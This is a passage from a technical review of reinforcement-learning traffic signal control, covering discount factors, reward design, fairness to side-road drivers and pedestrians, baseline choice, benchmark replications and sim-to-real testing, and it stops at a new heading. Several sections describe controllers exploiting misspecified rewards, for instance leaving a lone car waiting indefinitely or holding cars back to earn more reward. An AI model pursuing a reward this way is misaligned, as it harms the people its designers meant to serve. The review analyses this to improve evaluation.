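RL controllers nearly always use a discount factor below 1, and this can change which decision is best. Suppose a single car is waiting on a side road. The main road receives 0.4 cars a second and can clear 0.5 a second on green. Serving the side-road car takes 5 seconds of yellow and red, 1 second of green, and another 5 seconds of yellow and red, so the main road stops for 11 seconds.

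In the 11 seconds that the main road is stopped, 4.4 cars queue there. When its green returns, the queue shrinks by 0.1 cars a second and takes another 44 seconds to clear. The total waiting on the main road is the area of a triangle, ½ × 4.4 × 55 = 121 vehicle-seconds, or an average of 5.5 seconds for each of the 22 cars that arrive during those 55 seconds. If the signal never serves the side-road car, the car's wait grows by one vehicle-second every second, so after about two minutes it has waited longer than all the main-road drivers would have waited together. A controller rewarded for keeping the sum of the queues low would therefore serve it.

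Suppose the controller decides every 10 seconds and uses a discount factor of 0.8. A vehicle-second 10 seconds away counts for 0.8 of one now, and one a minute away counts for 0.26. If the discount applies smoothly over time, never serving the car adds a discounted delay of 10 / (−ln 0.8), or about 45 vehicle-seconds. Serving it adds a discounted delay of 77 vehicle-seconds to the main road, because all of that delay falls within the first minute, so the controller leaves the car waiting.

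| Discount factor per 10 seconds | Cost of serving the car | Cost of never serving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 95 |
| 0.95 | 108 | 195 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 121 | no limit |

The delays given for serving the side-road car exclude the 5 seconds it still waits, but including them would not change any of the comparisons. The controller serves the car once the discount factor is slightly above 0.9.

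A reward based on queue length counts a car that has waited ten minutes the same as one that has just stopped. If the controller favors the main road over a driver waiting on a side street, it will keep doing so until another car joins the side street or the main road gets quieter. Alignment researchers would call this reward misspecified, because it leaves out how long each driver waits, which its designers care about.

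Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*. If the north–south road is saturated and the reward is the number of cars released, the policy that earns the most reward keeps that road green permanently. Average travel time may not reveal the problem, because it covers only the cars that got through. Yan and colleagues found that a poor policy early in training could keep one road green all the time, moving its cars quickly while everyone else waited.

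They also found a problem with how controllers usually apply the discount. In their simulation, keeping the same phase takes 1 second, but changing it takes 6, including yellow and red. If both count as one step, the controller can collect the reward from cars that pass during yellow without a discount for the extra time. Yan and colleagues discounted by elapsed seconds instead. Without this change, their controllers had trouble learning good policies in light and heavy traffic.

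### Cars that the reward does not count

The proof also assumes that the reward includes every waiting car, but real detectors cover only part of the road. Ault and Sharon list published controllers that assume a range of 50 metres, 200 metres or no limit. At 7.5 metres per standing car, 50 metres of lane holds about seven cars. With that range, a lane with 7 waiting cars and a lane with 30 would both score −7, so the controller would get no extra penalty for letting the queue grow past seven cars.

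When junctions are close together, a controller scored only on its own incoming lanes can improve its score by sending cars into a road that is already full. Those cars leave the controller's queue and join the next junction's. When that queue reaches back into the first junction, it blocks cars that have a green light.

Pressure addresses part of this by subtracting the queue on the next road. It still leaves out queues two junctions ahead and, like queue length, it depends on what the detectors can measure.

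### Comparing rewards at a junction in Greater Manchester

Rewards are hard to compare across papers because the roads, traffic and learning algorithms all differ. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) changed only the reward. They modelled a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester in SUMO and calibrated the traffic with 3.5 months of data from roadside cameras. An emulated signal controller enforced minimum greens and the gaps between phases. The RL program chose between the main road and the side roads, and could extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time.

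For each of twelve rewards, they trained ten controllers and kept the best one. They tested it 100 times at each of three traffic levels, the highest slightly above the junction's capacity. The table shows the average time in seconds that each vehicle spent standing still.

| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles/hour | 2,117 vehicles/hour | 2,400 vehicles/hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
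| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Time lost | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

The researchers scored the controllers on stopped time, but those rewarded for stopped time did much worse in heavy traffic than those rewarded for speed. They suggest this is partly because speeds and queues describe a single moment, while stopped time also depends on what happened earlier. They also point out that rewarding speed penalises slow-moving traffic, which a queue count misses. Rewards based on the change in delay or waiting, which seven earlier papers had used, were among the worst.

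The differences between the top few rewards are less certain. A hundred tests of one trained network measure that network's performance, not how well its reward usually works, and keeping only the best of ten hides how often training went badly. The published results also list identical figures for queue length and demand-adjusted time lost, so one row is probably a copying error. The discount factor may matter too. It was 0.8, and the program decided every 0.6 seconds while extending a green, so a queue 10 seconds in the future counted for only about 2% as much as one now. A reward that looks poor with such a short horizon might do better with a longer one.

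Other comparisons rank the rewards differently. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a reward based on the change in waiting time gave the shortest average wait, 4.4 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for a queue reward and 320 seconds for one based on waiting time itself. But in Greater Manchester, a reward based on the change in stopped time did worse than one based on stopped time itself. In Su and Deng's LightSim experiments, the controller rewarded for low pressure ended with shorter queues than the one rewarded for short queues. The throughput reward came last there, as it did in Greater Manchester.

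### Pedestrians

The Greater Manchester comparison left out pedestrians, and Chen and colleagues report that only one of the 160 papers in the systematic review accounted for them. Yet regulations in Germany, the UK and China require signals to treat pedestrians' and drivers' delays equitably.

*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) added pedestrians to the same junction. The program could also choose a phase that stopped all cars and let people cross. Each reward was a weighted sum of a vehicle part and a pedestrian part, and the program could extend a green for any length of time. The table gives average waits in seconds in normal and oversaturated traffic.

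| Reward or rule | Vehicles, normal | Pedestrians, normal | Vehicles, oversaturated | Pedestrians, oversaturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 850 | 14.4 | 850 |
| Delay, 80% weight on pedestrians | 8.4 | 47 | 20.9 | 143 |
| Delay, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26 | 21.0 | 47 |
| Queue length, equal weights | 7.9 | 16 | 19.8 | 18 |
| Vehicle-actuated | 10.6 | 38 | 38.1 | 56 |

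The first controller hardly ever let pedestrians cross, but it had the shortest vehicle waits of all 30 rewards in normal traffic, so anyone who looked only at vehicles would have picked it. Each test lasted 30 minutes, so pedestrians who arrived at a steady rate and never got a green would have waited about 900 seconds on average by the end.

Shifting the weight towards pedestrians largely fixed this for the delay reward, and made little difference to vehicles in normal traffic. With a throughput reward, however, raising the pedestrian weight from 50% to 95% increased the average pedestrian wait in normal traffic from 24 to 101 seconds, and vehicles waited longer too. Weights that work for one reward or junction therefore can't be assumed to work for another. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton favour rewards based on speed or queues partly because these worked without any such tuning. Their printed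 formula for the speed reward adds pedestrian waiting instead of subtracting it, which would reward the program for keeping pedestrians waiting. The short pedestrian waits in the results suggest the code had the right sign.

In later simulations, controllers have served both pedestrians and vehicles well. The controller in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cut the average pedestrian wait from 5.9 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.1 seconds. It changed phase more than five times as often as the fixed-time signals, so the result depends heavily on how realistically the simulator models the time lost at each change.

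### Making long waits expensive

Extra terms in the reward can also protect a driver stuck on a side road. Raeis and Leon-Garcia designed one that grows with the time each car has already waited. For every second that a car waits, the controller loses 1 + α(2d − 1), where d is the number of seconds the car has waited so far and α sets the strength of the fairness term. Over a wait of w seconds this adds up to:

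w + α × w²

With α at zero, one car waiting 60 seconds adds the same penalty as six cars waiting 10 seconds each. With α at 2, the penalty is 7,260 for the single long wait and 1,260 for the six short ones. The α term also makes serving the lone car the better choice in the side-road example. Even with a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty would be about 8,100 for never serving the car and less than 2,000 for serving it, including the squared waits on the main road.

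In simulation, this term reduced both the longest wait and the 95th-percentile wait, which only one driver in twenty exceeded. But max pressure did about equally well on the minor road with no fairness term and no training. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also warn against pursuing equality for its own sake, since a signal that makes everyone wait equally long can still let few cars through.

Yan and colleagues instead rewarded the controller for each car it released. The reward was the car's travel time raised to a power η, so releasing a car that had been held up for longer earned more. If η is too high, the controller can gain by holding cars back. With η at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, releasing a car that has taken 50 seconds earns 50 now or 0.99 × 51 ≈ 50.5 a second later, and waiting remains the better choice until the car has taken 99 seconds. Yan and colleagues derived an upper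 bound on η to prevent this, and got their best results with η at 0.25.

Few researchers have focused on fairness. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) still calls it largely overlooked in traffic control, and proposes adding it to systems like SCOOT and SCATS rather than to another learned controller. *DeCoR* (2026) multiplies the longest wait by the length of the queue and adds exponential penalties for extreme delays, for both pedestrians and drivers.

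### Setting limits instead

Another answer is to leave the reward alone and limit what the controller may do. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, set limits on how long a light may stay green and on how many times in a row the controller may skip a phase or a light. The program learns to maximise:

reward − λ × (violations − c)

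Here c is the level of violations that the designers tolerate, and λ is a penalty that rises during training while violations exceed c. The designers therefore don't have to choose a weight by hand, but violations can still occur. Violations are averaged over the lights at a junction, so with 12 lights, one that breaks the limit all the time adds only 0.083, which may be less than c.

A rule outside the learned policy can strictly enforce a limit by removing the forbidden choices before the controller picks one. The added delay can be small. In the side-road example, requiring the signal to serve the side road once in two minutes would add 121 vehicle-seconds of waiting, or about 2.5 seconds for each of the 48 main-road drivers who arrive in that time. But the limit only sets the longest wait. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a plain queue reward, the controller would still keep a lone side-road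 driver waiting for the full two minutes every time.

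## Choosing test roads and baselines, and repeating published results

A simulated delay of 40 seconds per car means little without the delay under another controller, the baseline, on the same roads with the same traffic. A reported gain depends as much on the baseline's quality as on the learned controller's. Almost any learned controller looks good against a fixed-time plan with badly chosen green times.

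### Gains over fixed-time plans

Ault and Sharon cite a 2017 controller as cutting delay by up to 73% compared with fixed-time signals. Mousavi, Schukat and Howley did report a 73% cut in their 2017 preprint, *Traffic Light Control Using Deep Policy-Gradient and Value-Function Based Reinforcement Learning*, but it was relative to another learned controller with a much smaller neural network. Delay per car was 41.4 seconds with the small network and 11.0 with the large one. They also tested a fixed-time plan with equal greens, but showed that comparison only in graphs. Their junction had two phases and similar traffic from every direction, so equal greens at least divided the time correctly. The same plan would be a much weaker baseline where a busy road meets a quiet side street.

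Green length matters too. Mei and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning controller at one junction in CityFlow, where cars took 117 seconds on average to get through. The table shows its apparent improvement over four baselines.

| Baseline | Average travel time (s) | Cut by the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, 10-second greens | 924 | 87% |
| Fixed-time, 30-second greens | 553 | 79% |
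| Max pressure | 304 | 62% |
| SOTL | 212 | 45% |

Both fixed-time plans give every phase the same green time, regardless of its traffic. If each change of phase takes 5 seconds, a signal with 10-second greens spends a third of its time changing, and one with 30-second greens spends a seventh. A researcher who tested only against the 10-second plan could truthfully report an 87% cut, even though SOTL, a simple rule that needs no training, achieves most of that cut.

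Genders and Razavi (2019), in *An Open-Source Framework for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, tuned every controller before comparing them. On a simulated road with two junctions and three hours of varying traffic, they tried many combinations of settings for each controller, ran each combination eight times and kept the best combination. The fixed-time plan had only one setting, the length of the green. They then ran each tuned controller 32 more times. Max pressure gave the shortest and most consistent trips. Two deep RL controllers did about as well as the tuned fixed-time plan and a version of Webster's formula that recalculated the timings from recent traffic. SOTL, the strongest simple rule in the table above, came last, with trips almost twice as long as the next worst controller's.

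One of the two learners, a deep Q-learning controller, did well in peak traffic but badly in light traffic, and it left some drivers with much longer trips than most. Genders and Razavi suggest that training may have fitted it to the busy period, when the rewards were largest. Both learners were also more sensitive to their settings than max pressure or Webster's formula. Genders and Razavi warn that finding the best settings may require testing dozens or hundreds of combinations, and that poor settings can lead to wrong conclusions about a controller.

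### Commercial and actuated baselines

Few researchers have compared a learned controller with the systems that cities buy. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton, 2021) compares three, all trained with a reward for short queues, in the traffic simulator Vissim. The main baseline was MOVA, which estimates the traffic in each lane from detectors in the road, calculates an index from the delays, and changes phase when the index falls below a threshold. The other baselines were Surtrac, which schedules approaching cars in groups, and a fixed cycle. Each test lasted an hour and included two six-minute peaks. The table gives the total delay in thousands of vehicle-seconds.

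| Controller | Two phases, no turning | Four phases | Eight phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 143.7 | not run | not run |
| Surtrac | 29.0 | not run | not run |
| MOVA | 27.2 | 260.3 | 165.5 |
| Actor-critic learner | 26.4 | not run | not run |
| Deep Q-learning, "dueling" version | 28.3 | 135.2 | 72.6 |
| Deep Q-learning, "dueling double" version | 21.3 | 155.6 | 71.2 |

At the simplest junction, the best learner caused 85% less delay than the fixed cycle but only 22% less than MOVA, a saving of 2.8 seconds per car. The paper's text gives this saving as 1–2 seconds, which does not match the published totals. The other two learners were within 4% of MOVA, one better and one worse.

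The gap was much wider at the more complex junctions, where delay under the learners was roughly half that under MOVA. This might be because a learner can exploit a larger choice of phases. But MOVA has many internal parameters that an engineer would normally adjust to the site, and Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues had no engineer to do this. In another version of the paper, they describe MOVA as "highly optimized" for the simplest junction. The gap was therefore smallest where the baseline was strongest, and the experiment cannot show how much of the gap at the other junctions would remain if MOVA were properly tuned. The researchers had not fine-tuned the learners either, but they picked the best-performing learner of each type for the tests.

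Actuated control is the usual practice on real streets, where it is more flexible than in many simulations. American controllers commonly arrange the eight movements at a four-way junction in two "rings" of four. One movement from each ring runs at a time, and a "barrier" stops main-street movements from overlapping with cross-street ones. If one left-turn queue empties before the opposite one, the controller can end that left turn alone and let the straight-on traffic in the same ring start. Experiments that allow only a few fixed phases omit this flexibility.

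*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* compares RL with an actuated baseline that had detectors for every movement and was optimised separately for each traffic pattern with Synchro, a signal-timing program. The learned program picks the next pair of movements, and a filter removes any pair that would break the minimum greens or cross the barrier too early. RL cut average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement. The reduction was 11–14% for straight-on traffic on the main street and 23–32% for the cross street.

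These results come from SUMO simulations of one hypothetical junction, with no right turns, uncalibrated driver behaviour and the same traffic that the program was trained on. The researchers also limited the tests to traffic between half of capacity and slightly above it, because lighter or heavier traffic leaves an adaptive controller little to improve. Part of the gain may come from better information, since the learned program received the number of vehicles in every lane, whereas an actuated controller reacts only to its detectors. Getting those counts on a real street would require cameras or cars that transmit their positions. Even so, a gain of 11–32% over a well-tuned actuated signal is stronger evidence than a much larger gain over an untuned fixed-time plan.

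### RESCO's replication on grids

By 2021 several groups had claimed the best RL controller, each on roads of its own choosing. Ault and Sharon built RESCO (Reinforced Signal Control), a benchmark in SUMO, to compare the controllers on the same roads. They rebuilt four types:

- Independent deep Q-learning gives each junction its own neural network, which sees only local traffic. Ault and Sharon had published this design themselves a year earlier.
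- IPPO uses nearly the same network but learns the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values.
- MPLight uses one network for every junction, with pressure as both its input and its reward.
- FMA2C adds "managers", which set goals for whole districts, above the "workers" at each junction.

The baselines were max pressure, a greedy rule that serves the phase with the most queuing and approaching cars, and the fixed-time plans that came with the road models. Every controller chose a phase for 10 seconds at a time and could detect vehicles up to 200 metres away. Ault and Sharon trained each learner with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions during training. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different controllers.

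Before making any new comparison, Ault and Sharon checked that their versions of the controllers reproduced the published results. On an artificial grid of 16 identical junctions, MPLight's published improvement over max pressure was 13%, and RESCO's version achieved 11%. On another 16-junction grid, FMA2C's published results showed it beating the greedy rule by 4% and independent deep Q-learning by 19%. In RESCO it beat them by 20% and 44%. Mistakes in rebuilding the controllers are therefore unlikely to explain the results of their new comparisons.

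### The reversal on Cologne and Ingolstadt roads

Ault and Sharon then used the calibrated road models of Cologne and Ingolstadt. From each city they took a single junction, a corridor of several junctions and a congested district. The table gives the average delay in seconds for the best training episode (one complete simulated run).

| Task | Independent deep Q-learning | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
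|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, single junction | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, district | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |
| Ingolstadt, single junction | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, district | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |

FMA2C had beaten independent deep Q-learning by 44% on the artificial grid, but it did worse than independent deep Q-learning on all six tasks. MPLight also did worse on all six, and caused 3.5 times as much delay on the Cologne corridor. Both designs are more elaborate than independent deep Q-learning, and both had looked better on the regular grids that their inventors used.

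Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight failed because it uses the same neural network at every junction. When junctions are identical, what the network learns at one applies to all the others. In Cologne and Ingolstadt the junctions differ in shape and are irregularly spaced, so a decision that suits one may not suit the next. Ault and Sharon conclude that performance on synthetic roads is a poor guide to performance on realistic ones, even when the synthetic task is difficult.

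The benchmark had its own biases. Ault and Sharon used the detection range from their earlier paper, and their own design won. They also kept each learner's settings the same on every road, so MPLight or FMA2C might have done better with tuning. However, engineers installing a controller at hundreds of junctions would prefer one that didn't need separate tuning at each.

### What the best episode hides

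The 78-second delay reported for MPLight in the Ingolstadt district comes from episode 64. With further training, its delay eventually rose above 200 seconds. Ault and Sharon explain this in the text and show the full learning curves, but the later rise is not in the table.

IPPO also looks better than it should when judged by its best episode, which gives it the lowest delay on four of the six tasks. But it never settled on a good policy on the Cologne corridor or in the Ingolstadt district, and at the single Cologne junction it settled on a much worse one than independent deep Q-learning did. Over the last ten episodes of training, independent deep Q-learning had the lowest delay on every task except the Cologne district.

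Choosing the best episode favours unstable controllers even when nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose a controller's delay averages 60 seconds and varies randomly between episodes with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the delays follow a bell curve, the best of 100 episodes will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, or 47.5 seconds. A steadier controller that averages 55 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second will have a best episode of about 52.5 seconds. Ranked by best episode, the first controller would be 5 seconds ahead, although it is 5 seconds worse on average.

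Ault and Sharon also averaged the best results over five seeds, but this does not remove the bias, because chance had already helped produce each of those results. Keeping the best of several trained controllers creates a similar bias. Among ten equally good controllers, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

Engineers can sensibly install the network saved at episode 64 instead of the final one, which avoids the damage done by later training. But the score used to choose that network overstates its performance. A fair estimate requires choosing the network on one set of simulated days and measuring its delay on another.

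### Rankings in LibSignal

Mei and colleagues compared ten controllers a year later, and their results partly confirm RESCO's. On the Cologne corridor in SUMO, cars took 96 seconds to get through with their version of MPLight and 60 with independent deep Q-learning. In RESCO, the times were 102 and 59 seconds. MPLight's weakness on this road in SUMO therefore does not depend on one group's code.

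The table shows average travel times in seconds in SUMO. PressLight is another learner that uses pressure as its reward.

| Road | Max pressure | Independent deep Q-learning | PressLight | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction from CityFlow's data | 138 | 92 | 98 | 183 |
| Cologne, single junction | 57 | 50 | 55 | 1,134 |
| Cologne, corridor | 60 | 60 | 77 | 70 |
| Artificial grid, 16 junctions | 144 | 143 | 147 | 206 |
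| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 350 | 342 | 354 | 418 |

In Mei and colleagues' tests on the Cologne corridor, max pressure, a conventional controller, did slightly better than independent deep Q-learning and clearly better than every other learner. This contradicts their claim that deep Q-learning and similar methods beat the conventional controllers "all the time". Independent deep Q-learning had a large lead at one junction, but it was less than 3% ahead on the artificial grid and in Hangzhou.

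IPPO looks far worse in Mei and colleagues' comparison than in RESCO, at least partly because they report each learner's result after 200 simulated hours, although they trained IPPO for 2,000. In RESCO's grid tests, IPPO and FMA2C needed about 1,400 episodes to settle, while the methods based on Q-learning needed about 100. A ranking after 200 hours therefore partly measures how fast each method learns, which is useful if training time is limited, but it does not show which method would eventually produce the best controller.

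Some of the differences between learners are too small to rank them. At the junction from CityFlow's data, run in CityFlow, two learners averaged 104 and 106 seconds, each with a standard deviation of about 3 seconds. The ranking can also depend on which score is reported. On the Manhattan network in CityFlow, independent deep Q-learning averaged 16 seconds less travel time than max pressure, but about 700 fewer cars finished their trips.

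### One junction or 164

Ault and Sharon's six tasks are more varied than one grid, but a city has hundreds of junctions. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) argues that "control a traffic signal" covers many tasks. Junctions differ in their number of lanes, permitted turns and traffic, and each combination is a separate learning problem. Researchers who test a method at one junction and recommend it for traffic signals in general are generalizing from one problem to hundreds.

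To measure the difference, they took six of RESCO's controllers and tested them at 164 junctions modelled on Salt Lake City. They trained a separate network for each junction, so a learner did not have to apply what it had learned at one place to another. At each junction they divided the controller's average delay per vehicle by that of a reasonable but untuned fixed-time plan. A score below 1 is therefore an improvement. The overall score weights each junction by how common its type is:

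overall score = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score at junction type i, and pᵢ is the share of junctions that belong to that type. Large failures at a minority of junctions can outweigh improvements at the rest. For example, a controller that scores 0.8 at 70% of junctions and 3.0 at the other 30% has an overall score of 0.56 + 0.9 = 1.46, which is worse than the untuned plan.

IPPO scored 0.84 at the single Ingolstadt junction, meaning 16% less delay than the untuned plan. Over the 164 junctions it scored 1.7, or 70% more delay, and came last. Max pressure and a tuned fixed-time plan did significantly better than all four deep RL controllers. The conventional controllers' scores varied much less from junction to junction than the deep RL controllers' did. Jayawardana and colleagues point out that tuning a fixed-time plan is easy on an ordinary computer.

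They warn against reading this as evidence that RL does not suit traffic signals, and encourage further studies. One reason for caution is that they focused on the resources needed to test many junctions and set aside those needed to tune the learners' settings and train with several seeds at each. Better-tuned learners might have failed less often. But the results show that a method's score at one junction can be a poor guide to its performance across a city. The same thing happened with cart-pole, a standard exercise outside traffic in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Four learning methods all achieved a perfect score on the usual version, but their scores differed across 576 versions with different physical properties.

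### Simple rules that match deep RL

Max pressure did well in several of these comparisons, and researchers have since improved it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Expression might be enough*, noticed that the rule counts only queuing cars and ignores moving ones. It can therefore stop a group of cars that is about to cross the junction because a shorter queue is waiting on the other street. Their version, Advanced-MP, keeps the current phase if:

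W × (moving cars that could reach the junction before the next decision) > highest pressure of any phase

Advanced-MP keeps the current green if the number of moving cars approaching it, multiplied by a weight W that the designer chooses, is greater than the highest pressure of any phase. Otherwise it switches to the phase with the most pressure. It calculates pressure from the average queue per lane on the roads into and out of the junction. With a speed limit of 11 metres a second and a decision every 15 seconds, it counts moving cars up to 165 metres away. Suppose six moving cars are within that distance on the street with the green, nobody is queuing there, and the cross street has a pressure of 4. Max pressure would switch, because 4 is more than 0, so the six cars would have to stop and the junction would lose 5 seconds to yellow and red. With W at 1, Advanced-MP keeps the green, because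 6 is more than 4.

Zhang and colleagues tested it in CityFlow on traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. The table gives average travel times in seconds for three of the six data sets. Efficient-CoLight was the best of the earlier learners, and Advanced-CoLight is a new learner that receives the same information as the Advanced-MP rule.

| Controller | Learned? | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 1 | New York |
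|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | No | 428 | 496 | 1,507 |
| Max pressure | No | 274 | 289 | 1,180 |
| MPLight | Yes | 297 | 315 | 1,321 |
| CoLight | Yes | 272 | 297 | 1,066 |
| Efficient-CoLight | Yes | 257 | 282 | 1,032 |
| Advanced-MP | No | 254 | 279 | 1,060 |
| Advanced-CoLight | Yes | 246 | 270 | 970 |

Plain max pressure beat MPLight on all six data sets, although MPLight's inventors had reported a 13% advantage over it on their artificial grid. Advanced-MP beat Efficient-CoLight on all five data sets from Jinan and Hangzhou, but by only about 1% on the two shown here, and it was nearly 3% slower in New York. Zhang and colleagues also tried several values of W and reported the best result, which slightly favors Advanced-MP, just as reporting a learner's best episode favors the learner. Advanced-MP and the best earlier learner seem about equal, but Advanced-MP needs no training.

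Learning still helped, as Advanced-CoLight was about 3% faster than the Advanced-MP rule in Jinan 1 and Hangzhou 1, and 8.5% faster in New York. Zhang and colleagues averaged the last ten test episodes over three separate runs, so these gains do not depend on one lucky episode. Their summary is less careful. They report gains of 13.54% over the best earlier rule and 6.01% over Efficient-CoLight, but both figures are for New York alone. In Hangzhou 1 the gains were 5% and 4%.

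Much of the improvement from MPLight to Advanced-CoLight came from better inputs rather than a better learning method. But when Zhang and colleagues gave their learners the number of all moving cars on each road, including those too far away to reach the signal in time, the learners did worse than with no count of moving cars. Researchers have continued to combine pressure-based control rules with learning, for example in *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025).

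### What a sound comparison reports

A sound comparison needs baselines tuned as carefully as the learned controller. At a minimum, these are a fixed-time plan with optimised green times and max pressure with a suitable minimum green time. Where a junction already has actuated or adaptive signals, the baseline that matters is the existing system with an engineer's settings for that site.

The comparison also needs many junctions, which researchers should choose before they see the results. Training a network at every junction takes a lot of computation, so Jayawardana and colleagues tried grouping similar junctions and testing one from each group. Using about 80 groups for the 164 junctions estimated the overall score reasonably well, and generally better than a random sample. They recommend publishing the list of chosen junctions and reporting the spread of scores as well as the average,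 so readers can see how often a method fails.

Researchers should then train each method with several seeds at each junction and report the spread between them. They should also report performance either at the end of training or from a saved network tested on traffic that wasn't used to choose it. Eighty junctions with five seeds each make 400 training runs per method. Mei and colleagues needed 62 minutes to train one deep Q-learning controller in SUMO, and at that rate 400 runs would take about 17 days on one machine. Trying ten combinations of settings for each run would take nearly six months, although researchers can run many of the simulations in parallel.

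Other researchers need the code to repeat a published result. Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most earlier results were hard or impossible to reproduce, partly because few groups had published their code. They printed step-by-step descriptions of their own algorithms, but anyone repeating the experiment would still need a Vissim licence and MOVA, whose owner does not publish its inner workings. The code for the 2026 comparison with actuated control is available only on request. Ault and Sharon published RESCO's code in full, so Jayawardana and colleagues could run the same controllers at 164 other junctions a year later.

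## Testing a trained controller under conditions it was not trained on

Most of the comparisons above tested a controller in the same simulator it was trained in, with the same drivers, perfect detectors and often the same traffic. Real streets differ in all of these, and the performance a policy loses on them is called the sim-to-real gap. *Sim2Signal*, the benchmark from September 2026, splits the gap according to the four parts of the decision problem.

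| Part | What can differ | Street example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | h(s), the reading the sensors give when the true state is s | A camera misses a car on a rainy night |
| Action | g(a), what the signal does when the controller requests a | The light cannot change until a countdown shown to drivers has run out |
| Transition | T, the chance of each next state after an action | Cars pull away slowly on snow, so a green releases fewer of them |
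| Reward | R, the measure of success | The city also wants fewer near-crashes, but the controller learned only to shorten queues |

Researchers cannot change these conditions one at a time on a real street, so the benchmark's developers trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the street. Their ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou. Each place supplied one single junction and one group of 3 to 16 junctions. The developers first adjusted the vehicles until the travel times of a controller trained in CityFlow differed between the two simulators by 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they altered SUMO in 33 ways, nearly all affecting only one part of the problem, and measured how much longer trips took.

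They did this with two learned controllers, deep Q-learning and PressLight, and 18 methods of compensating for the change. Every method started from the same controller, which had trained for 200 simulated hours, and could then use up to 300 more one-hour episodes, at most 100 of them in SUMO. At one rush hour each weekday, 100 episodes on a real street would take 20 weeks.

In most of the tests, the developers scored each mitigation method by the average of its five best evaluations out of as many as 100, but they evaluated the unmodified controller only once. This favours mitigation, so a small improvement is weak evidence that a method helps, but a result where mitigation made trips longer is convincing.

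Every kind of gap between training and test conditions made the controllers perform worse. Late signal changes reduced performance the most, but mitigation recovered most of that loss. For faulty sensors, different driving and a different goal, a mitigation method that helped on one network could make performance worse on another.

### Signals that change late

The controllers in *Sim2Signal* decide every 10 seconds. If drivers see a 20-second countdown, each decision takes effect 20 seconds after it is made, so two earlier decisions are still pending whenever the controller makes a new one. Suppose 12 cars are queuing north–south and 6 east–west, the north–south street has the green, and both pending decisions keep it green. One car leaves every 2 seconds, and every 10 seconds one more arrives north–south and two east–west. When the new decision takes effect, 4 cars will be queuing north–south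 and 10 east–west. A controller that serves the longer current queue would wrongly choose north–south again, because the east–west queue will be longer by then.

Delay prediction corrects this. The method called Delayed-Q trains a model f that estimates the next state from the current state and action. With two decisions pending, it computes:

predicted state = f( f(s, older pending action), newer pending action )

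The controller then picks the action with the highest Q-value in the predicted state instead of the current one. PRLight, another method, predicts the traffic at the end of the countdown in a single step.

The table gives average travel times in seconds for deep Q-learning with a 20-second delay.

| Network | No delay | Delay, no mitigation | Trained with the delay, no prediction | Delayed-Q | Max pressure with the delay |
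|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 82 | 554 | 390 | 96 | 582 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 127 | 2,171 | 238 | 139 | 280 |
| Cologne, 1 junction | 55 | 188 | 174 | 58 | 193 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions | 83 | 498 | 502 | 136 | 532 |
| Hangzhou, 1 junction | 114 | 356 | 334 | 327 | 505 |

Training with the delay helped much less than predicting its effect. Delayed-Q shortened trips in all 80 combinations of network, delay and base controller, even though it assumed a 20-second delay and the actual delay was as long as 60 seconds. But at the single Hangzhou junction, it recovered little of the performance lost to the delay. Its advantage elsewhere is too large to come from selecting the best five evaluations, especially since the same selection was applied to the methods without prediction.

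Real signals also forbid many phase changes, so a trained controller's choice may not be carried out. The developers tested this on the four American networks, which came with real signal plans. In one setting at the single Tempe junction, the unmodified controller chose a forbidden change 256 times in an hour, and trips averaged 1,001 seconds. Retraining it under randomly chosen rules and removing forbidden options before it chose cut the average to about 166 seconds, compared with 151 seconds with no restrictions.

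### Sensors that miss cars

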